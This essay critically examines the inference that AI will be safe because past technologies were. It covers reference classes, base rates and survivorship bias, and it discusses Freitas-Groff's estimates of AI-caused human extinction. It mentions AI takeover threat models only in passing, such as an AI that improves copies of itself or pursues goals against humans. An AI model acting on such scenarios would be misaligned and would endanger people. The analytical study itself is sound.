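# Inferring that a new technology is safe because earlier ones were: how to reconstruct and test the argument

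## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

The safety-record argument is that a new technology will probably be safe because most past technologies turned out to be safe. A related argument is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the risks of this one. Štěpán Los named this second argument the argument from overestimation in 2023. Either argument can be made about any new product, such as a food additive or a pacemaker, but the recent dispute is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Speakers use both arguments to answer warnings that AI systems could do grave harm or even end human life. Critics reply that these speakers picked their past cases by how those cases turned out, and so assumed what they had to prove.

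### How people make the argument

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues from history in two places. He first writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, has set off a "moral panic", a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. Later, when he asks whether AI will kill everyone, he discusses the Greek myth of Prometheus, whom the gods condemned to perpetual torture for bringing fire to mankind, and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which he presents as a modern version of the myth. He grants that fire can burn down entire cities, and that such stories may have been useful because they made people take the risks of new technologies seriously. But he argues that fire also kept people warm and safe and became a foundation of civilization,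 and that the myth leaves out "the far greater upside of most – all? – new technologies". He adds that modern people can reason about a new technology instead of panicking as premodern people did.

He hedges this by writing that many new technologies "have led to bad outcomes" and that a moral panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. Part of his case rests on what AI is rather than on how earlier technologies fared. He dismisses killer AI on the ground that AI is a machine without goals, no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

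To illustrate the pattern of panics, Andreessen refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper articles about the dangers of technologies that were then new. According to Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die*, some of the articles date from the nineteenth century, and the collection covers typewriters, radio, cars and air travel.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, cited the same archive in a public debate in Toronto sixteen days after Andreessen's essay came out. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) records the motion, which was that AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. LeCun told the audience that Socrates had opposed writing because people would lose their memory, that the Catholic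 Church had opposed the printing press for fear of losing control of dogma, and that the Ottoman Empire had banned the press and, according to some historian, hastened its decline. Bengio objected that AI has no precedent because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had made "that very argument" about computers 50 years earlier. He added that people once thought train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

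In an interview with The Hub before the debate, LeCun gave a different reason for calm, which was that making AI safe is an engineering problem similar to making turbojets safe. He uses turbojets as an example of how engineers remove a danger, not as another example of an exaggerated fear, so a person could accept this comparison while rejecting the list of exaggerated fears.

In 2023 LeCun used the printing press to deny that AI threatens human survival, but by 2026 he was using it to oppose restrictions on who may have AI. A listener could accept either conclusion without the other. In a 2026 keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) reproduces in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said the dangers of bad actors using AI for cyberattacks or for a bioweapon recipe were "very widely overstated". He likened limits on access to AI to limits on printing in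 the fifteenth century. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the technology fair VivaTech he again cited the Church and the Ottomans, and added the example of email, which brought spam and scams that people then dealt with.

### Three claims about the past

People who argue this way conflate three claims: that past technologies were safe, that past warnings were wrong, and that one past warning was wrong. The same example can be cited for all three, such as the fact that trains did not suffocate their passengers, as some people had feared. But the claims support different conclusions and need different evidence.

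The argument starts from the claim that past technologies were safe and concludes that the new one will probably be safe too. Its premise is about the technologies themselves, so it would hold even if nobody had ever warned of anything. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, comes close to stating the argument in this form. In a conversation about AI, his colleague Alex Rampell asked how to make the outlook "seem less scary". Horowitz replied, according to the transcript at Versolexis, that "The history of technology is things have always gotten better." Rikki Schlott makes the same point in the title of her Cato Institute commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), which continues that history "Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse".

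However, Horowitz and Schlott both speak of lives getting better, which is a looser standard than safety. A technology can bring a net benefit and still kill many people. Cars kill people every day, yet most drivers would say that cars have improved their lives. Before counting past technologies as safe, a speaker has to say how much harm, and what kind, would make one unsafe, which few do.

The claim that past warnings were wrong is about the people who warn, and the conclusion it can support is that today's warnings are probably exaggerated too. This is now the most common form of the argument in opinion columns. Niall Kitson, in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), holds that any new technology brings "some kind of unnecessary and overblown existential panic", and recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned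 that the monster could soon be in control. In PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026), the columnist lists overpopulation, the end of oil, a new ice age, acid rain, the hole in the ozone layer and the Y2K computer fault, and then says that the predictions about AI "sound like every other fear we've heard for generations". Several of those fears had nothing to do with a new technology, so they belong in the list only if it is about how often people warn of disaster of any kind.

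Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* comes closest to a calculation. It cites nine panics, including those over writing, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera and video games, concedes that AI could be different, and then proposes a bet: "the historical ledger is lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided". This appeals to a frequency, so readers can at least ask what was counted.

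Even if every past warning about a new technology had been mistaken, that would not by itself show that the next technology is safe. If a smoke detector goes off at random, its alarm is no evidence that the kitchen is on fire, or that it isn't. A warning can also exaggerate a real danger. If a critic predicts that a new drug will kill a thousand people and it kills a hundred, the critic overestimated the risk, but the drug is still unsafe.

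"The warning was wrong" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the predicted thing did not happen, or that it happened and people now approve of it. A false alarm is a warning about a hazard that later evidence shows to have been absent or negligible. A smoke detector set off by burnt toast gives a false alarm, but one that wakes a family in time to put out a fire does not, even though the house survives. Some of the favourite historical examples are not false alarms in this sense. The Church feared that printing would cost it control of dogma, and *Dossier* lists the Reformation first among the things that followed. An anonymous reader commenting at Transformer, a site that covers AI, says that the monks were in a sense correct about the press, and that later generations accept the result because they grew up with it.

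One mistaken warning shows only that warnings can be wrong. A headline in the investment newsletter Schiff Sovereign infers far more, that today's "AI doomsayers" are wrong because the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machines) were wrong in 1811. The article itself is about jobs and relies on a much broader claim, that overall employment rose with every major technological advance in history. If that claim is true, it is what supports the conclusion, and the Luddites only illustrate it.

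A single case has one legitimate use, as a counterexample, and LeCun uses one this way in his reply to Bengio. If someone argues from certain premises that a technology will bring disaster, and the same premises were true of another technology that brought none, then the premises do not guarantee the conclusion. But they must have been true in the earlier case. Bengio spoke of machines that could design and produce improved copies of themselves, so the reply works only if computers could do that 50 years ago, not if people at the time merely said they could.

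### The terms

Most of the terms needed to judge the argument come from logic and statistics, and examples from commuting are enough to explain many of them.

A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone groups a new case to see how often an outcome occurs. A commuter who wonders whether tomorrow's 8:15 train will be late can look at all the trains on the line, all the 8:15s, or only the 8:15s on winter Mondays. Tomorrow's train may belong to all three classes, and the commuter cannot tell from the timetable which one to use.

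The base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. If the 8:15 train was late on 30 of its last 200 runs, the base rate of lateness is 15 per cent. If 30 of the 200 runs were on winter Mondays and 12 of those were late, the base rate in that smaller class is 40 per cent. To calculate either rate, the commuter needs the total number of runs as well as the number of late ones.

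A statistical syllogism draws a conclusion about a single case from a claim about its class. It has the form "most Fs are G, this is an F, so this is probably G". For example, most 8:15 trains arrive on time, tomorrow's train is an 8:15, so tomorrow's train will probably arrive on time. The safety-record argument has the same form, with technologies in place of trains. The inference relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case can be treated as one more draw from the same pool as the old ones. A commuter cannot assume this about tomorrow's train if the drivers have called a strike for that day.

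Logicians judge arguments by two standards, deductive validity and inductive strength. An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. For example, nobody under 18 may buy a ticket for a certain film and Ben is 16, so he may not buy one. A valid argument can still have false premises. An argument is inductively strong to the degree that its premises make its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. For example, Ben has eaten in the canteen 50 times and never fallen ill, so he will probably not fall ill today. If he then learns that the canteen's refrigerator broke down overnight, his premise is still true but his conclusion is less probable. New facts cannot weaken the argument about the film in this way while its premises remain true.

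The safety-record argument is inductive, and its premise is that most earlier technologies were safe, so a critic can't refute it by naming one dangerous technology, such as the airship. That example would refute the premise that all of them were safe. Speakers who say "every" or "always" therefore invite this objection, even though "most" would support their conclusion just as well.

Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed a hidden selection as if they were all the cases. A visitor who admires an old town's houses from 1800 and decides that builders were better then makes this error, because the bad houses have since fallen down or been demolished. The selection can also be explicit in the description of the class. An outcome-defined class is one whose membership depends on how things turned out, such as "patients who recovered" or "technologies that proved safe". The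 recovery rate among patients who recovered is 100 per cent, regardless of how the hospital treated them.

In logic, an argument begs the question when it rests on a premise that someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept. In ordinary English, the phrase often just means raising a question. Suppose a firm's director says that the accountant must be honest because he has given his word that he is. Anyone who doubts the accountant's honesty has the same doubt about his word. An argument that begs the question can still be deductively valid. In "the accountant is honest, therefore the accountant is honest", the conclusion must be true if the premise is. An argument can also suffer from survivorship bias without begging the question, as when the visitor to the old town reasons from a bad sample but does not assume his conclusion.

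Critics say the arguments of Andreessen and LeCun have both faults, a charge that amounts to circularity. Los sets out this charge in numbered premises in a 2023 post. He argues that their examples are all technologies that turned out safe, so a premise about how people misjudge new technologies in general covers only the safe ones. In his view, a speaker who applies that premise to AI must already assume that AI will turn out safe, which is the point in dispute.

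## Writing out the premises

Neither Andreessen nor LeCun sets out his argument step by step, so a critic has to reconstruct it first. Los thinks that both men rely on the following argument from overestimation:

- P1: People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
- P2: AI is a new technology.
- C1: People probably overestimate the risks of AI.

The safety-record argument has the same form and shares its second premise:

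- P3: Most new technologies turn out to be safe.
- P2: AI is a new technology.
- C2: AI will probably turn out to be safe.

P1 and P3 are themselves conclusions. Nobody has observed new technologies in general, only trains, radio, coffee and so on. A speaker therefore reasons in two steps, first from some past cases to new technologies as a whole, and then from new technologies as a whole to AI. The historical examples support only the first step. The second step is a statistical syllogism, and it is easier to judge with a number in place of "most":

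- A share r of new technologies turn out to be safe.
- AI is a new technology.
- So the probability that AI will turn out to be safe is r.

The argument from overestimation takes the same form if r is the share of new technologies whose risks people overestimate. The two shares can differ, so evidence for one does not establish the other. In both arguments, "most" or "usually" means only that r is above one half. The safety-record argument leaves a 45 per cent chance that AI will be unsafe if r is 0.55, and a 5 per cent chance if r is 0.95. A person could accept the 5 per cent figure and still want strict safeguards. Andreessen's phrase "most – all?" covers every value from just over one half to 1.

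A speaker also has to say what r counts. Suppose nine harmless technologies each drew one alarming prediction, and one dangerous technology drew eleven accurate ones. People overestimated the risk of nine technologies out of ten, but only nine of the twenty predictions were too alarming. P1 is true if r counts technologies and false if it counts predictions.

Some people defend P1 without listing technologies that turned out well. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* attributes the public's aversion to new technology to status quo bias, which leads people to overvalue what they already have, and to a tendency to avoid uncertainty. But people can prefer what they have without misjudging how likely a new technology is to hurt them. Other biases could also lead people to underestimate the danger. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that people ignore problems that are frightening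 to think about or expensive to fix. We would have to know which bias is larger before we could tell whether to raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

### The premises that speakers leave out

Even with a value for r, both arguments depend on premises that speakers rarely state:

1. The speaker fixed the class before knowing the outcomes.
2. The past cases are a fair sample of the class.
3. "Safe" (or "overestimated") has one meaning throughout.
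4. Enough time has passed to judge the past cases.
5. The new case is exchangeable with the old ones.
6. No known fact about the new case points to a better class.

A speaker who looks at the outcomes before drawing the boundaries of the class can get almost any value of r. In *§16. Reasoning from Samples*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce shows how easily this kind of mistake arises. He took the first name on each of five pages of a biographical index and found full dates for four of the people. Three of the four were born in a year ending in zero, and all four died on a day of the month divisible by three. From this he could have inferred that about three-quarters of eminent people are born in years ending in zero, when the true share is one in ten. Although the sample was random, he would have been wrong because he chose the trait after looking at the names, and any sample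 is peculiar in innumerable ways. Peirce's rule is to choose the trait before looking at the sample.

The same precaution applies to the class of technologies, which should be defined before anyone checks how each one fared. Andreessen generalizes about every new technology "that matters", but he does not say whether that includes the passenger airship, which people gave up as too dangerous. If a speaker can decide afterwards which technologies count, he can exclude any that ended in disaster, so no disaster can lower his r.

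Peirce calls a sample random if the method of drawing it would, in the long run, take every member of the class equally often, and he adds that approximate randomness is enough. According to Mayo (2014), in *The Supernal Powers Withhold Their Hands And Let Me Alone*, Peirce asked what would happen if some members of a population were twice as likely as the rest to enter the sample, and found that this weakens the conclusion but does not necessarily destroy it. Suppose 90 of the 100 technologies on a list are safe, but its compiler was twice as likely to include a safe technology as an unsafe one. Halving the 90 to correct for this leaves 45 safe technologies and 10 unsafe ones, so r is about 82 per cent and "most" is still true. If safe technologies were ten times as likely to be included, the same correction leaves 9 safe and 10 unsafe, and "most" is false. If the compiler included only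 safe technologies, the list gives no information about r.

P3 is easiest to make true if "safe" has an undemanding meaning. If a technology is safe when people are glad to have it, cars qualify, but C2 then means only that people will probably be glad to have AI. If a technology is safe when it has not ended human life, every past technology qualifies, including leaded petrol, which poisoned many children, so r is 1. If "safe" means "did little harm", leaded petrol fails, r is lower, and C2 becomes a claim about whether AI will do little harm. Each of these arguments is consistent, but it is a mistake to get a high r from one meaning and then state the conclusion in another, as when someone infers from the popularity of cars that AI will not kill anyone.

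The extinction meaning leads to a separate argument. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post on how to answer people who dismiss AI risk, states it as an induction: predictions of human extinction have never been correct, so such predictions are generally dubious. The post calls this "technically" valid but weak. "Valid" here means that the record is some evidence for the conclusion, not that the argument is deductively valid, since the premise could be true and the next prediction still correct. One weakness the post lists is that humanity can go extinct only once, so anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinction in it.

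In a lecture, *MS 473-474 (1903)*, Peirce called reasoning of this kind the "Pooh-pooh argument". It starts from the fact that someone has no evidence of a certain kind of thing and concludes that no such thing has ever existed or ever will. Peirce thought its justification very weak but the argument itself indispensable. It spares people from "imaginary disasters", and nobody could prepare for every disaster he can imagine. Its flaw, Peirce admitted, is that the unexpected "comes with a bang" when it does come. *MS 841 (1908)* gives the example of scientists' belief that no stones fall from the sky, which collapsed towards the end of the eighteenth century.

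Peirce defended the pooh-pooh argument on the ground that anyone who persists in it will eventually be led to the truth. The scientists who had denied that stones fall from the sky could change their minds. But nobody would be left to do so after an extinction, so his defence fails in the case where people most want to use the argument.

The age of the technologies matters because some harms take decades to appear. Suppose that 50 technologies are more than thirty years old and 50 are newer, and that 10 of the older ones have turned out to be harmful. If harm usually takes thirty years to show, the newer ones may all still look safe. A speaker who counts all 100 will report that 90 per cent are safe, but only 80 per cent of those old enough to judge are. Alexander names tobacco and leaded petrol among the dangers that people took seriously only after many had been hurt. Someone conducting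 an honest survey early in the history of either product could have listed it as safe.

Exchangeability allows AI to differ from earlier technologies, as long as the differences don't affect how likely or how severe the harm is. Peirce remarks that all existing things are alike in numberless respects and unlike in numberless others, so a critic has to name a difference that matters to the harm, not just say that AI is different. Bengio tried to do this in Toronto when he said that AI could design and produce improved copies of itself, since such a machine might leave people less time to correct their mistakes than trains did. A technology's surroundings can also change. *Memetic Judo #1* gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers have fallen back below 10 million. A forecaster who assumed that the country would keep needing as many of them would have been wrong,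 even though the horse itself had not changed.

Even if a new case is a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, what we learn about it may place it in a narrower class that gives a better estimate. Suppose a raffle has 100 tickets, of which 10 win. Ten of the tickets are red, and 6 of the red ones win. A player who draws a ticket blindfolded has a 90 per cent chance of losing. If she then takes off the blindfold and sees that her ticket is red, her chance of losing is 40 per cent. The draw was fair, and 90 per cent is still correct for tickets in general, but she should now use 40 per cent for her own ticket.

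Both sides in the dispute about AI claim to know more about its risks than they could infer from its being a new technology. *Memetic Judo #1* credits Connor Leahy with the idea of a technology's "blast radius", meaning how much damage it can do on purpose or by accident. A sword can do more damage than a club, an explosion in a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can level many cities. Someone who groups AI with the most powerful technologies of each age can also argue by induction, and will conclude that the damage keeps growing. Andreessen says that AI is a machine without goals. If he is right, that supports his conclusion far more than the history of electric lighting does.

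Another gap in the argument from overestimation is that the "people" in P1 may not be the same as those in C1. Those who feared the printing press or the train were mostly not the people who built them, whereas *Memetic Judo #1* points out that the people worried about AI include leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In a passage he contributed to the post, Will Petillo sets aside religious prophecies and counts only the doomsday claims that many relevant experts supported. Of the four he finds, he judges the Malthusian fear of overpopulation false, and the dangers from the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war real or probably real, though people have so far averted the worst. Petillo worked from memory and says that his judgements are partly subjective, so we can't take a value of r for expert warnings from his count, but it does give us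 a reason not to use the value for newspaper columnists' warnings instead.

### An overestimated risk can still be large

Even if all the missing premises are true and C1 follows, C2 does not. If people think that a technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and their estimate is ten times too high, the true chance is 2 per cent, which few people would call safe. If 2 per cent of flights crashed, an airport with 500 departures a day would lose ten planes every day.

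If people estimate a risk at p and their estimate is k times too high, the true risk is p divided by k. C1 means only that k is greater than 1. If k is 1.1, a feared risk of 20 per cent is actually about 18 per cent. To bring 20 per cent down to one in a million, k would have to be 200,000. Anyone arguing from "people exaggerate" to "there is nothing to fear" therefore needs an estimate of k, which a list of mistaken warnings does not provide.

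P1 can even be true when nobody has made a mistake. Ben Garfinkel writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that for a number of risks it is reasonable, on first hearing of them, to put the probability of an existentially bad outcome at roughly 10 per cent. Suppose that people do this for ten risks, and that one turns out to be real. In hindsight, they overestimated the other nine, so P1 is true with an r of 0.9. Yet one risk in ten was real, just as they had estimated. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days, and sees rain on one of them, has no reason to lower her forecasts because the other nine were dry.

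If these people now hear of an eleventh risk and again say 10 per cent, C1 is true of them, because their figure will probably turn out to have been too high. But the figure already allows for that, so they have no reason to change it. To justify a lower figure, a critic would have to show that events people gave a 10 per cent chance happened much less often than one time in ten. That requires past numerical estimates, and a newspaper that called the first computers "the controlled monster" gave no probability of disaster.

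### What the coffee example could establish

Many speakers give only a single case and no general premise. According to *The Doomers Were Right*, LeCun has compared fears of AI doom with fears about coffee, and Daniel Jeffries has argued for the comparison. Alexander summarized the coffee argument in 2024: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

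Alexander then tried to find a charitable reading. The speakers might mean that most technologies don't go wrong, which is P3, but he noticed that the same people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Or they might mean that the world never ends, so prophets of doom have a terrible record. But those who warned of overpopulation or global cooling predicted many deaths, not the end of everyone, and he says that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true. No one expected coffee to end the world, either. He also considered whether the example might work as an existence proof, a reminder of a rule of thumb, or one item of evidence.

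The coffee story is an existence proof, an example that shows something is possible. It shows that people can be wrong when they fear a new product. That is enough to refute someone who is absolutely certain that AI will bring disaster, but few people claim such certainty. Alexander doubts that the story should even make anyone more humble. Someone confident that he will lose the lottery has no reason to become less confident when he hears about a winner.

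Alexander admits that he once approved of an argument of the same form from his own side. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) recalls that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine", and that the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had thought this a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was impossible. He now asks how it is any better than the coffee argument, since a hostile reader could restate it as "at least one thing was possible, so superintelligent AI is possible".

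The two arguments have the same form, and both are acceptable if the conclusion is weak enough. Rutherford was wrong about the atom, so experts who call superintelligence impossible might be wrong. People were wrong about coffee, so people who fear AI might be wrong. Russell's conclusion is this weak, since he writes that none of it proves that AI will be the end of the world. The coffee argument fails because it has a stronger conclusion, that AI will be safe. Dismissing a danger requires showing that it is very improbable, and justifying costly precautions requires showing that it is probable enough to warrant them, but a single anecdote can't show either.

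If the coffee story is a reminder, it is meant to make listeners think of other panics they already know about, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. The argument then depends on P1, and coffee is an illustration. Alexander replies that listeners could just as well remember times when people worried too little, such as over global warming, the painkiller OxyContin, al-Qaeda, tobacco and lead. He says that anyone who relies on the reminder has to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. He concedes that nobody has done this, that it may be impossible in principle, and that insisting on it would rule out more than 90 per cent of discourse. Malcolm and Simone Collins's reply, *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, does at least analyse the patterns in both accurate and inaccurate predictions of doom, and it argues that fears about AI may be misplaced.

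But people have already warned about AI, so the share of past warnings that were mistaken is a more useful figure here than Alexander's comparison. If 80 of 100 warnings were mistaken, that share is 80 per cent, however many other dangers went unnoticed. Ignored dangers are relevant to claims that people are too fearful in general or that most technologies are safe. Tobacco, on Alexander's account, shows that a lack of warnings is not a sign of safety, but we can't learn from it how often warnings are mistaken.

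The last reading treats coffee as one piece of evidence among many. Alexander compares it to saying that Russia has good tanks as a reason to think it will win its war with Ukraine. No single fact like this could settle the matter, but a case has to consist of such facts. Whether each one should move a listener slightly depends, he says, on how the speaker found it. If a hundred aspects of war matter as much as tanks, and the speaker searched for one that favours Russia, the listener learns only that Russia is ahead in at least one, which he could have guessed. If the speaker came across the fact by chance, the listener learns a little more.

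Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that 90 per cent of past warnings were mistaken and that only 30 per cent were. He then gives any one warning a 60 per cent chance of having been mistaken, the average of the two. If a warning drawn at random from the record turns out to have been mistaken, he should favour the higher share by three to one, because that result is three times as likely under it. The probability that another warning drawn from the same record was mistaken rises to 75 per cent. But if the speaker went looking for a mistaken warning, he would have found one in either case, and the probability stays at 60 per cent. More examples chosen in this way do not change it, as long as history contains enough mistaken warnings to fill his list in either case.

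Coffee may not belong on such a list. In Alexander's example, kings and queens feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution. He notes that people who organized in coffee houses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution.

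## Choosing the reference class

A speaker has to decide which past cases to count before replacing r with an actual number. Andreessen counts the new technologies that matter. Someone else could count only computer programs, or only inventions that people feared at the time, and AI belongs to those classes as plainly as to his. Each class has its own base rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem, which is much older than the dispute about AI.

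### One case belongs to many classes

The English logician John Venn, in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, observed that every individual thing has an indefinite number of attributes and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who might move to Madeira for his health. If living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten consumptives, which is possible, the first statistic would suggest that Smith should stay at home and the second that he should go. Smith belongs to both classes, so the facts about him give no reason to prefer either figure.

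Combining the two figures doesn't help, because they are compatible with any success rate from 0 to 100 per cent for people like Smith. Suppose 100,000 English people have lived in Madeira and 90,000 of them came to harm, while 50,000 consumptives from all countries have lived there and 45,000 of them improved. If 2,000 people, like Smith, belong to both groups, they could all be among the 10,000 English people who escaped harm, or all among the 5,000 consumptives who failed to improve.

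The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. A theory of how confident people should be has to specify how to classify the case, and the confidence it recommends changes with the classification. A theory that allows any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but it gives people no guidance about what to expect.

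Hájek thinks part of the puzzle disappears if we treat every probability as relative to some condition. Smith has one probability of improving given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, just as Paris is one distance from London and another from Rome. It makes no sense to ask which distance is the real one. But Hájek concedes that Smith still has to know which probability to use when he decides whether to board the ship.

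### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known rule for choosing a reference class in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. His rule is to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. In his example, we want to know how likely a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis is to die. We should use the death rate among men of forty with tuberculosis, rather than the rate among all men of forty or all people with tuberculosis. A cautious doctor will also take an X-ray and use the death rate among patients whose films showed the same condition.

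Reichenbach justifies the rule by counting successful predictions. If half the patients in a class die, a doctor who predicts death for all of them will be right half the time. Suppose an X-ray then divides the class into two equal groups, with death rates of one quarter and three quarters. The doctor can now predict survival for the first group and death for the second, and will be right 75 per cent of the time. A division that leaves the death rate unchanged, such as one by the first letter of the patient's name, doesn't improve the predictions, so the doctor can ignore it. The figure also depends on what the doctor knows, just as the raffle player's chance of losing changed when she saw the colour of her ticket.

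Each new fact makes the class smaller, leaving fewer cases to learn from. A hospital might have records of 10,000 tuberculosis patients, of whom 600 were men of about forty. Perhaps 30 of those had similar X-rays, and 4 of the 30 also had the same job and the same earlier illnesses as the new patient. If all 4 survived, the doctor can't conclude that the new patient is almost certain to live, because with a true death rate of 40 per cent, 4 such patients would all survive about 13 per cent of the time. One or two more facts would leave only the new patient in the class, and his outcome isn't known yet.

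Reichenbach guards against this by requiring reliable statistics, but his rule doesn't specify how many cases are enough, or whether 30 very similar patients are a better guide than 600 less similar ones. The doctor has to weigh the closeness of the match against the number of cases, and two competent doctors may weigh them differently.

Reichenbach's rule can't help Smith either if nobody has kept records of consumptive English people in Madeira, because the English and the consumptives overlap and neither class contains the other. On the usual reading of Reichenbach, Smith can draw no conclusion until someone collects data on the overlap. Paul Thorn argues, however, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible without such data.

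Both difficulties arise with AI. The narrowest class is empty, because nobody has a record of what happens after people build a machine more capable than they are at everything. The wider classes overlap as Smith's do. AI is an invention, a consumer product and a possible threat to human survival, and nobody has data on superhuman things that belong to all three classes.

### What several classes give for AI

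In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find out how much the choice of reference class matters. He collected reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, and asked how likely a superhuman version would be to cause human extinction. He wanted starting points that forecasters could adjust, citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who report that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate.

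The table gives his main figures for a fifty-year period. He averaged the estimates within each class, giving less weight to those he found less credible or largely redundant.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimates | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Chance that the threat causes human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
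| AI systems so far | Chance that AI kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Chance of a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that could have seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction, given that none has occurred | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that they drive to extinction | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

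The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff includes known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, because people say that AI could end humanity too, and the known threats show how hard it is to kill everyone. He expects that class to give too low a figure, because an asteroid strikes by accident, whereas a superhuman AI could pursue a goal. He includes newly capable species because many people who worry about AI compare humans facing AI to animals facing humans.

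The estimates also vary widely within a class. About half of the large animal species that Freitas-Groff considers died out soon after humans arrived, so the extinction rate is 50 per cent if humans are the only newly capable species in the class. He knows of no other great ape that has driven a species to extinction, so the rate falls to 6.25 per cent when he averages over all eight great ape species, and to 0.11 per cent when he averages over about 450 primate species. All three calculations use the same extinctions and differ only in the number of species they average over.

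Earlier inventions are the reference class closest to the safety-record argument. No invention has wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff starts by assuming that extinction is as likely as survival, then lowers the probability of extinction as the number of survived inventions grows. With n inventions, his estimate is 1/(2n + 2). His figures imply a count of 81 if he counts threatening inventions one by one, which gives a risk of about 0.6 per cent, and a count of 9 if he groups them into distinct categories, which gives 5 per cent. Grouping similar inventions therefore makes the estimated risk about eight times as high. He thinks these figures should perhaps be treated as an upper limit, because they leave out everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

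With consumer products, the result depends on what counts as going wrong. In his American data, manufacturers recalled 58.5 per cent of car models at some point in fifty years. Only 1.35 per cent of new drugs were withdrawn for safety problems, and recalls covered 0.021 per cent of meat by weight. His best guess for the chance that a car owner dies from a defect in a particular component is about 3 in a billion. A reader could use the same class to argue that AI will probably go wrong or that it almost certainly won't, depending on whether they treat an AI disaster as more like a recall or a death.

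Of the classes in the table, existing AI systems resemble future ones most closely, so Reichenbach's rule seems to favour them. But when Freitas-Groff wrote, he could find at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed people, and more reasonably fewer than ten. To estimate the chance of an event that kills everyone, he had to assume how quickly incidents become rarer as they become deadlier. The chance of 8 billion deaths is effectively zero if deaths follow a normal distribution, but his highest estimate is about 1 in 10,000 per year if they follow a Pareto distribution, in which extreme events are less rare. None of the distributions fitted the data well enough to pass a statistical test, and he warns readers to be very sceptical of the results. The fifty-year maximum in the table looks like a slip, because it is identical to his ten-year maximum. At 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance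 over fifty years would be about 0.5 per cent.

Taking all the classes together, Freitas-Groff puts the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Critics call this method "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer the other's class with one that better suits its own view. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of estimates still suggests a reasonable range, and that readers can see which class a high or low estimate relies on.

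His last point seems the most useful. If one person puts the risk at 7 per cent and another at 1 in 20,000, the first may be relying on what humans did to other animals and the second on asteroids. They can then argue about whether AI is more like a new species or an asteroid, which is easier than arguing about two numbers. The range is less informative because it depends on which classes he thought of and how he weighted them.

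### Whether "technology" is one class

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in 2023 that "technology" is too mixed a class to predict anything from. She called using it a bucket error, Anna Salamon's term for treating separate things as if they were one. In Salamon's example, a little girl misspells a word and runs away in tears, insisting that she can be a writer. The girl has put being a writer and being good at spelling in the same mental bucket, so a spelling mistake seems to her to mean that she can't be a writer.

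Elmore's category of technologies includes controlled fire, the plough, a hair clip, a rechargeable vape, a computer virus and the glucose monitors that keep people with diabetes alive. They all apply knowledge of the natural world, but we can infer very little from that about whether a given one will hurt anybody. She adds that enthusiasts often leave out nuclear bombs and chemical weapons, even though these are technologies too. In her view, it would be just as accurate to call AI a weapon, or eventually an alien mind, and each description would lead to a different forecast.

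Elmore objects to using one very broad reference class to answer every question, including whether a machine more intelligent than people could be dangerous. She would still use a reference class for some questions, such as looking at other machine-learning models to predict what an AI system will be able to do. Her objection doesn't come from a dislike of technology, which she thinks has, as a whole, done more good than harm so far.

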